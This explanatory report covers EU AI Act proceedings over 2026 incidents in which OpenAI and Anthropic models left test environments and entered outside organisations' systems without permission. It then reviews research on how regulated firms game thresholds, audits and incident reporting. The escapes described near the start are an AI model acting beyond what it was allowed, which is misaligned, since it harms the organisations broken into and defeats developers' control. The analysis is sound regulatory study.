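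The latest report, from December 6, is *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It relays a Bloomberg story in which unnamed sources say formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. On the record, the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

The proceedings would concern incidents in the summer of 2026, when models from both companies reached the internet during tests and entered outside organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model got into those of three other organisations. (Google and Meta have had similar incidents.) The Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers there. California's Attorney General has already sued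 OpenAI over the same break-in, and so has a legal nonprofit, according to Bot Mutiny.

### The text of the exemption

Three articles of the Act matter most:

| Article | Key words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2(6) | "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Exempts models and systems that someone develops and puts into service only for research |
| 2(8) | "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | Exempts research, testing and development before release, except "testing in real world conditions" |
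| 55 | "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" | Requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from all three, and also to test models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |

Article 2(6) exempts a model for as long as research is its only purpose. Article 2(8) covers work done on a model before its release, so it can apply even if the company intends to sell the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of what they build, so Article 2(8) is the more natural defence for them.

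A company *places a model on the market* when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of its business. *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use, either to someone else or for the company's own use in the EU. Neither definition mentions accidental release.

### Whether an escape ends the exemption

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

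This fits the wording of Article 2(8) well. Releasing a model is a deliberate act by a company, and the article has no exception for accidents. The exception for tests in real-world conditions doesn't help the Commission much either. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check compliance. A model's exit from a simulation against its developer's wishes doesn't meet that definition.

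Under Scannell's reading, companies would still not be free to break into other people's computers. Article 2(8) requires them to follow other EU law while they test, and laws on hacking or product liability might apply. But these laws mostly deal with damage after it happens, while Article 55 requires companies to reduce the risk beforehand.

The best argument against Scannell is that Article 55 expressly includes risks from development. If the Act covered nothing before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training starts, so at least one duty applies before a model could be released. Under one of the Act's recitals (introductory notes that courts use to interpret it), models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

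Scannell's side can answer that, under the same recital, the duties on providers should apply once a model is on the market. A company might therefore have to review the risks of development when it releases a model, but have no duties for a model it never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A court could reasonably accept either side's reading of the text.

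The research exemption in Article 2(8) may cover one model but not another. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, broke into Hugging Face. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the test was not a pre-release test of that model, and Article 2(8) would be a poor defence. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

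Andrš argues that the Act may still cover models that companies keep in-house. For example, a company that uses a model in its own work could be putting a system into service. That is harder to argue if the work is done in California, because the definition refers to use in the EU. The Commission's case is therefore probably strongest on the model OpenAI was selling and weakest on the in-house model that did the most.

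OpenAI could also argue that the Commission's new powers don't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in July. OpenAI already had duties under the Act then, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The Commission could avoid that dispute by focusing on later conduct, such as how well OpenAI contained its models after August 2.

The company could still be fined if the break-in was an accident, because the Act allows fines for negligence as well as intent. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel quoted by Soares, raises a similar problem with product liability, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without its consent. Gori asks whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent this. The AI Office asked about environments that models can't break out of, which suggests that it intends to consider those precautions.

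### The Commission's stated position

The Commission has described the exemption in several ways:

- In the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers to common questions, research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.
- In September it told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".
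- In October an anonymous official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping a lab.
- In December, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

These statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose two companies test models with equally weak isolation. One model escapes and disrupts a business in France, while the other by chance does not escape. Under the official's reading, the Act applies only to the first company. Under the September reading, both companies have failed to reduce a risk, and the AI Office can act before an accident happens. Scannell would say that neither company has broken the Act.

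The October reading looks like a compromise that would let the Commission act on an embarrassing case without supervising every experiment. It also has the least support in the text, since Article 2(8) doesn't make the exemption depend on what happens after a test goes wrong. The September reading has better support because Article 55 uses the word "development". The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which predate the incidents, already treated the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, so the Commission didn't invent this reading to use against OpenAI.

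The subject of the investigation is easier to defend. In a July 31 statement quoted in Fortune (2026), the European Commission listed loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks under the Act. Elsewhere, the Commission says that providers of systemic-risk models must consider what a model can do autonomously and as an agent, although it calls its views on agents preliminary. If the Act applied, these incidents would be close to its central purpose.

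### Commercial work presented as research

Before any of these incidents, researchers had worried about companies deliberately using the exemption. Yew and colleagues cite Japan's use of a research exemption to continue whaling as one precedent for avoision of the Act.

Suppose a company trains a powerful model that it calls a research model and never sells, but uses it to write most of the code for the products it does sell. Article 2(6) should not apply, because research is not the model's only purpose. Article 2(8) is more useful to the company, since the model never reaches the market. The recital on internal use might still defeat that argument. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to obligations.

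It would be hard to prove that the research label was false, because AI companies do study their unreleased models, often with the same staff and computers they use for commercial work. Officials would learn more from how a company used the model than from how the company labeled it. If most of the model's output went into products, research was not its sole purpose.

The whaling case also shows what may follow a ruling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan resumed whaling there the next year under a new programme that described the research better. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly hunted whales for profit in its own waters. Withdrawal would be more expensive for AI companies, because they would give up their customers in the EU.

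### The code of practice

In 2025 the Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and most other leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

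Companies that sign and follow the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the Commission text republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories are following the code. Companies that haven't signed must explain their own methods and can expect more questions. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

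Signing also has a drawback for companies, because officials can compare their detailed promises with what happened. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies have kept these promises. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Breaking the code would be useful evidence that a company had broken the Act, though it isn't an offence in itself. In California, OpenAI's safety framework creates a similar problem for the company.

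But the code can't settle the dispute over testing. If Article 2(8) covers an escaped model, signatories' promises about unreleased models remain voluntary, and the AI Office could criticise a company for breaking them but not fine it.

The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the July break-in. OpenAI may have changed its behaviour because enforcement was approaching. But the July incident was far larger and another company had already noticed it, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet.

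Herbosch argues that the July incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be. One reason may be that an incident is defined as serious only if it harms health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A model that only enters and explores a company's systems might cause none of these harms.

### Predicted responses to a ruling

The Commission could end a case without answering the legal question, because the Act lets it accept binding commitments from a company and close the matter. The Bartz settlement similarly ended that case before an appeals court could review it. If the Commission fines the company, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which could take years.

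Companies would probably respond to a ruling in several ways. All of these are predictions, and nobody has yet documented them as responses to this dispute:

| If the ruling finds that | Predicted response | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption covers escaped models | Companies keep their strongest models in-house for longer | The gap between training and release grows while internal commercial use of the models increases |
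| The exemption covers escaped models | Companies describe more commercial work as research | Internal records show "research" models doing product work |
| The exemption covers escaped models | The Commission asks legislators to narrow Article 2(8) | A published proposal that cites the ruling |
| The Act applies once an escape affects the EU | Companies keep risky tests away from anything connected to the EU | Test plans and contracts start to exclude European systems |
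| The Act applies throughout development | Companies isolate their tests better | Inspections find fewer escapes per thousand tests |
| The Act applies throughout development | Companies release some models sooner, because waiting no longer spares them any duties | The gap between training and release shrinks, and internal plans cite the ruling |
| The Act applies on either basis | Companies report fewer incidents voluntarily | Reports from companies fall while reports from victims do not |

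A longer gap before release would, by itself, be weak evidence of avoision. Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models in November for safety reasons, and that pause would look the same from outside. To tell the two apart, officials would need to know whether the company was using the unreleased models to make money.

A ruling against the companies might also lead them to retire a model once officials start asking about it. Pandit warns that a provider can say it has shut a model down and switched to another. The Commission's guidelines limit this tactic because they treat versions from the same main training run as one model. To confirm the prediction, officials would have to find that a company had replaced a model soon after a request without fixing the weakness in its tests.

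The most worrying effect is that fines can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose a company's model escapes and does minor damage, and the possible fine is €100 million. If the company reports the escape, it has a 30% chance of being fined, for an expected loss of €30 million. If it stays silent, it has a 15% chance of being found out and would then certainly be fined €150 million, for a lower expected loss of €22.5 million. If the AI Office halved the fine for companies that reported promptly, the expected loss from reporting would fall to €15 million, making it the better choice.

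These figures are invented, but the Commission's scientific advisers have already warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. A regulator that builds its first cases on self-reported incidents should be especially careful to reward disclosure, or companies will disclose less in later reports.

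## Simulated firms that learn to game a rule

No court has ruled on the AI Act's research exemption, so nobody can yet check the predictions about how companies would respond to a ruling. Even after one, researchers couldn't apply a different rule to the same companies and compare the results, but they can with simulated firms. They specify what the firms want and how they make decisions, then change the rule or the audits. The firms behave as the researchers assumed they would, so a simulation can show that a kind of gaming is possible but not how common it is.

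### Moving up to the pass mark

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that students tend to do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school chose students by how many books their parents owned, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

In their model, one side publishes a test that gives each applicant a result *f* of 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). An applicant with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* with the highest value of

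*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −1, so a rejected applicant moves only if passing would cost less than 2.

In an invented example, 40 firms have true safety scores of 41, 42 and so on up to 80, and a regulator wants to approve those with at least 60. A firm can inflate its reported score without becoming safer, at a cost of 0.2 per point. It is worth paying 1.8 for nine extra points, but not 2 for ten.

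If the pass mark is 60, the nine firms from 51 to 59 all move to exactly 60, because further points would cost more and gain them nothing. Ten firms now report 60 and none reports 51 to 59, so there is bunching at the mark and a gap just below it. The regulator could respond by raising the mark:

| Pass mark | True scores of firms that inflate | Unsafe firms approved | Safe firms rejected | Total cost if all 21 safe firms were to pass |
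|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51–59 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 56–64 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 69 | 60–68 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 75 | 66–74 | 0 | 6 | 24 |

With the pass mark at 69, the regulator approves exactly the firms it wanted to approve. Firms still bunch at the mark, but they are now safe firms that had to inflate their scores to pass.

For simple costs like these, Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a good mark from examples. They tried it on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. Simulated spammers altered their posts to get past the filter. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong.

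A higher mark increases what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the "social burden", the average cost to deserving applicants of doing what they would need to do to pass. In the example it rises from zero at a mark of 60 to 0.43 at 69. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can't make its decisions more accurate in this way without increasing the burden.

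The rule can also burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose inflating a score costs a small firm 0.4 per point and a large firm 0.2. If both have a true score of 62, the large firm pays 1.4 to reach 69 and passes. The small firm would have to pay 2.8, so it gives up, although it is just as safe.

### Adding audits

A regulator can also check whether the reported scores are true. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the model and let applicants choose between faking and honest improvement. Faking now costs

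*c* + *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the fake, *p* the chance that an audit detects it, and *L* what the applicant loses if caught.

In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, exaggerate their assets for 0.2 or exaggerate their income for 0.3. Being caught exaggerating costs another 2. If audits detect 5% of exaggerations, exaggerating assets has an expected cost of 0.3 and is the cheapest option. If they detect 40%, the expected cost is 1.0 for exaggerating assets and 1.1 for exaggerating income, so the applicant earns the credential. A detection rate of 20% for both would have been just enough to make earning the credential cost no more than exaggerating.

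The lender has to audit both claims, though. If it detects 40% of false asset reports but only 5% of false income reports, the applicant can exaggerate income for 0.4, which is still less than the credential costs. The asset audit would look successful because false asset reports would disappear, but the applicant would still be cheating.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that stopping all gaming isn't always the best policy. Some people lose little when caught, so deterring them could take more audits than is worthwhile, and audits sometimes accuse honest people. Some remaining gaming therefore doesn't prove that an audit system has failed.

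### Firms that learn and copy

These models assume that everyone knows the rule and immediately works out the best response. In a June 2026 simulation, firms instead learn from experience over many periods.

In each period, a firm chooses a strategy from a short list that includes ordinary compliance, bare compliance, testing the boundary, using a loophole and openly breaking the rule. It then updates its estimate of how much that strategy earns. The simulation uses a simple form of Q-learning, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the latest result but, unlike the full method, doesn't count expected future rewards. For example, if a firm expects a loophole to earn 10 but earns 20 from it, moving the estimate a fifth of the way gives 12. Firms also copy their rivals, so a profitable strategy can spread to firms that haven't tried it.

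The regulator either keeps the rule fixed or revises it in response to what it observes, mainly by moving the legal threshold and changing how often it audits. The simulation measures harm to consumers and the share of firms close to the threshold. It calculates that share twice, once from firms' actual behavior and once from the regulator's data.

Making a fixed rule precise enough for a computer to check raised the share of firms whose conduct was near the line from 0.367 to 0.411. In the regulator's data, the share rose from 0.281 to 0.403. An analyst with only those data would have estimated a change in conduct almost three times as large as the actual one, because the clearer data also made existing clustering easier to see.

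The simulation then compared ways of revising the precise rule, with 30 runs of each:

| Regulator's approach | Share of firms near the line | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Ordinary revisions | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Regulator that learns by trial and reward | 0.382 | 0.184 |
| Anti-gaming design | 0.379 | 0.177 |

Ordinary revisions reduced harm slightly but did not reliably change clustering, since many firms moved to the new line. The anti-gaming design adds memory, random selection for audits and checks on whether conduct causes harm, within the same enforcement budget. It lowered harm by 0.025, or about 12%, and the share of firms near the line by 0.032, or about 8%. The improvement was modest, as more firms were still near the line than under the vague rule, and the regulator had to intervene more often.

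In 288 runs of the simulation with varied settings, firms that learned faster tended to cause less harm. This doesn't support the idea that precise rules teach firms to exploit them and that better learners do more harm. The extra copying that a precise rule was assumed to encourage also had little effect. Removing it in a separate set of runs lowered the share near the line only from 0.413 to 0.405.

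The clustering result also depends on how "near" is defined. With a band nearly twice as wide, the anti-gaming design made almost no difference, because the wider band included firms that complied with some margin.

The author therefore claims only that the model's assumptions are enough to produce behaviour that looks like gaming, not that precise rules are undesirable. Even this claim needs care, because the simulation's precision setting also changes how much firms copy and how much harm loopholes do, so part of the link between precise rules and harm was built in. The differences from the fixed precise rule in clustering and harm are statistically significant, except for the effect of ordinary revisions on clustering. Significance here means only that a difference is unlikely to come from random variation between runs.

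### Gaming a series of audits

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a measure of fairness, between 0 and 1, in each of 12 rounds, along with the number of people the figure covers.

In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true value. It flags the report if the difference is more than

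1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the reported value and *n* the number of people. This allows for chance differences, which are larger in small samples. If the reported value is 0.5, the auditor tolerates a difference of 0.031 for 1,000 people and 0.098 for 100. A company that overstates its result by 0.05 can therefore escape by reporting on fewer people.

The simulated company can game three things:

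- **Timing.** It reports a result from two rounds earlier, or reports honestly only in the rounds when it expects an audit.
- **Evidence.** When its true result is poor, it cuts the sample from 1,000 people to 100 and overstates the result by 0.05.
- **Definition.** It chooses a reading of the measure that always adds 0.05, or calculates five versions and reports the highest.

The table shows how many rounds passed before the auditor caught three of these tactics:

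| Audit policy | Definition that adds 0.05 | Smaller sample | Honest only when audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, known in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4 | Never | Never |

The minimum-sample policy did best overall. It was the only policy that caught firms using the smaller sample, and it was no slower than ordinary audits at catching firms using the favourable definition. The random schedule was faster on average only because its first audit tended to come earlier.

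With a minimum sample of 500 people, the auditor would also flag an honest company that serves only 300. The minimum also gives companies a new threshold to cluster at. For a sample of exactly 500 and a reported value of 0.5, the auditor tolerates a difference of about 0.044, so a company could report on 500 people and overstate its result by 0.04 without being flagged.

Auditing more often after a suspicious gap took longer to catch the favourable definition, but halved the harm in unaudited rounds. However, this policy used eight audits instead of four, and a fixed schedule of eight would have reduced the harm by the same amount. Its advantage is that the extra audits go to suspicious companies, while an honest one is audited only twice.

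Regulators should also care who is missing from a report, because harm can seem to have almost disappeared if they look only at the people in it. Burnat and Davidson measure harm by multiplying the size of the misstatement by the number of people affected. With audits every third round, harm in unaudited rounds to people covered by the report was 400 for the favourable definition and 39 for the smaller sample. Harm to people left out of the report rose from zero to 534.

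More audits also mean more false alarms. With audits every third round, the auditor wrongly flagged an honest company at least once in 16.5% of runs. A stricter test reduced this to 4%, but took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reported the best of five results.

The company that was honest only when audited escaped detection under every policy because it knew the schedule. Keeping the schedule secret should help a lot. If the auditor secretly picked four of the 12 rounds at random, a company that overstated its results in eight rounds would have a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, since all four audits would have to fall in its honest rounds. A company that cheated in just one round would still escape two times out of three, and secrecy alone wouldn't stop a company from shrinking its sample.

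The simulated company follows a fixed script, so it doesn't weigh profits against penalties or change its behaviour after the auditor catches it. Burnat and Davidson based their settings loosely on published studies of how online platforms report content moderation in the EU, but the reports themselves are synthetic. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding weaknesses in an audit policy, but it can't predict which tactic a real company would choose.

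### Evidence from pollution monitoring

Air pollution data can test the assumption that people behave differently when they know nobody is measuring. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study parts of the US where ground monitors ran every sixth day. Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days, mainly because pollution fell briefly on monitored days. The effect was strongest when a city was at high risk of breaking the rules.

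The US Environmental Protection Agency's watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), has also examined monitors that run on predictable schedules. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot rose by 9% when monitors that run every third day were off. But only about 36% of sites with intermittent monitoring had worse air on average at those times. Some polluters probably exploit a known schedule, but a model in which every firm does so would exaggerate the problem.

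*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested the accuracy of pollution reports and the effect of better audits. The 473 industrial plants in the study normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when actual pollution was often above it. Independent checks found that 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The June simulation measures the same difference between conduct and data.

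For half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a recheck but not when one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants' pollution fell too. Because the plants were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that the reform worked, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the unannounced checks.

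The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution most. This contradicts the simple pass-mark model, in which firms far from the mark don't change their behavior. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants well above the limit, so these plants had a reason to improve even if they couldn't meet the limit.

Researchers could run similar tests on AI companies once the high-risk duties begin. They could compare companies' internal logs from audited and unaudited periods, and look for sudden drops in sample size when results are poor. To test whether companies copy one another, they would need to know when each company adopted a tactic and when it learned that a rival had got away with it.
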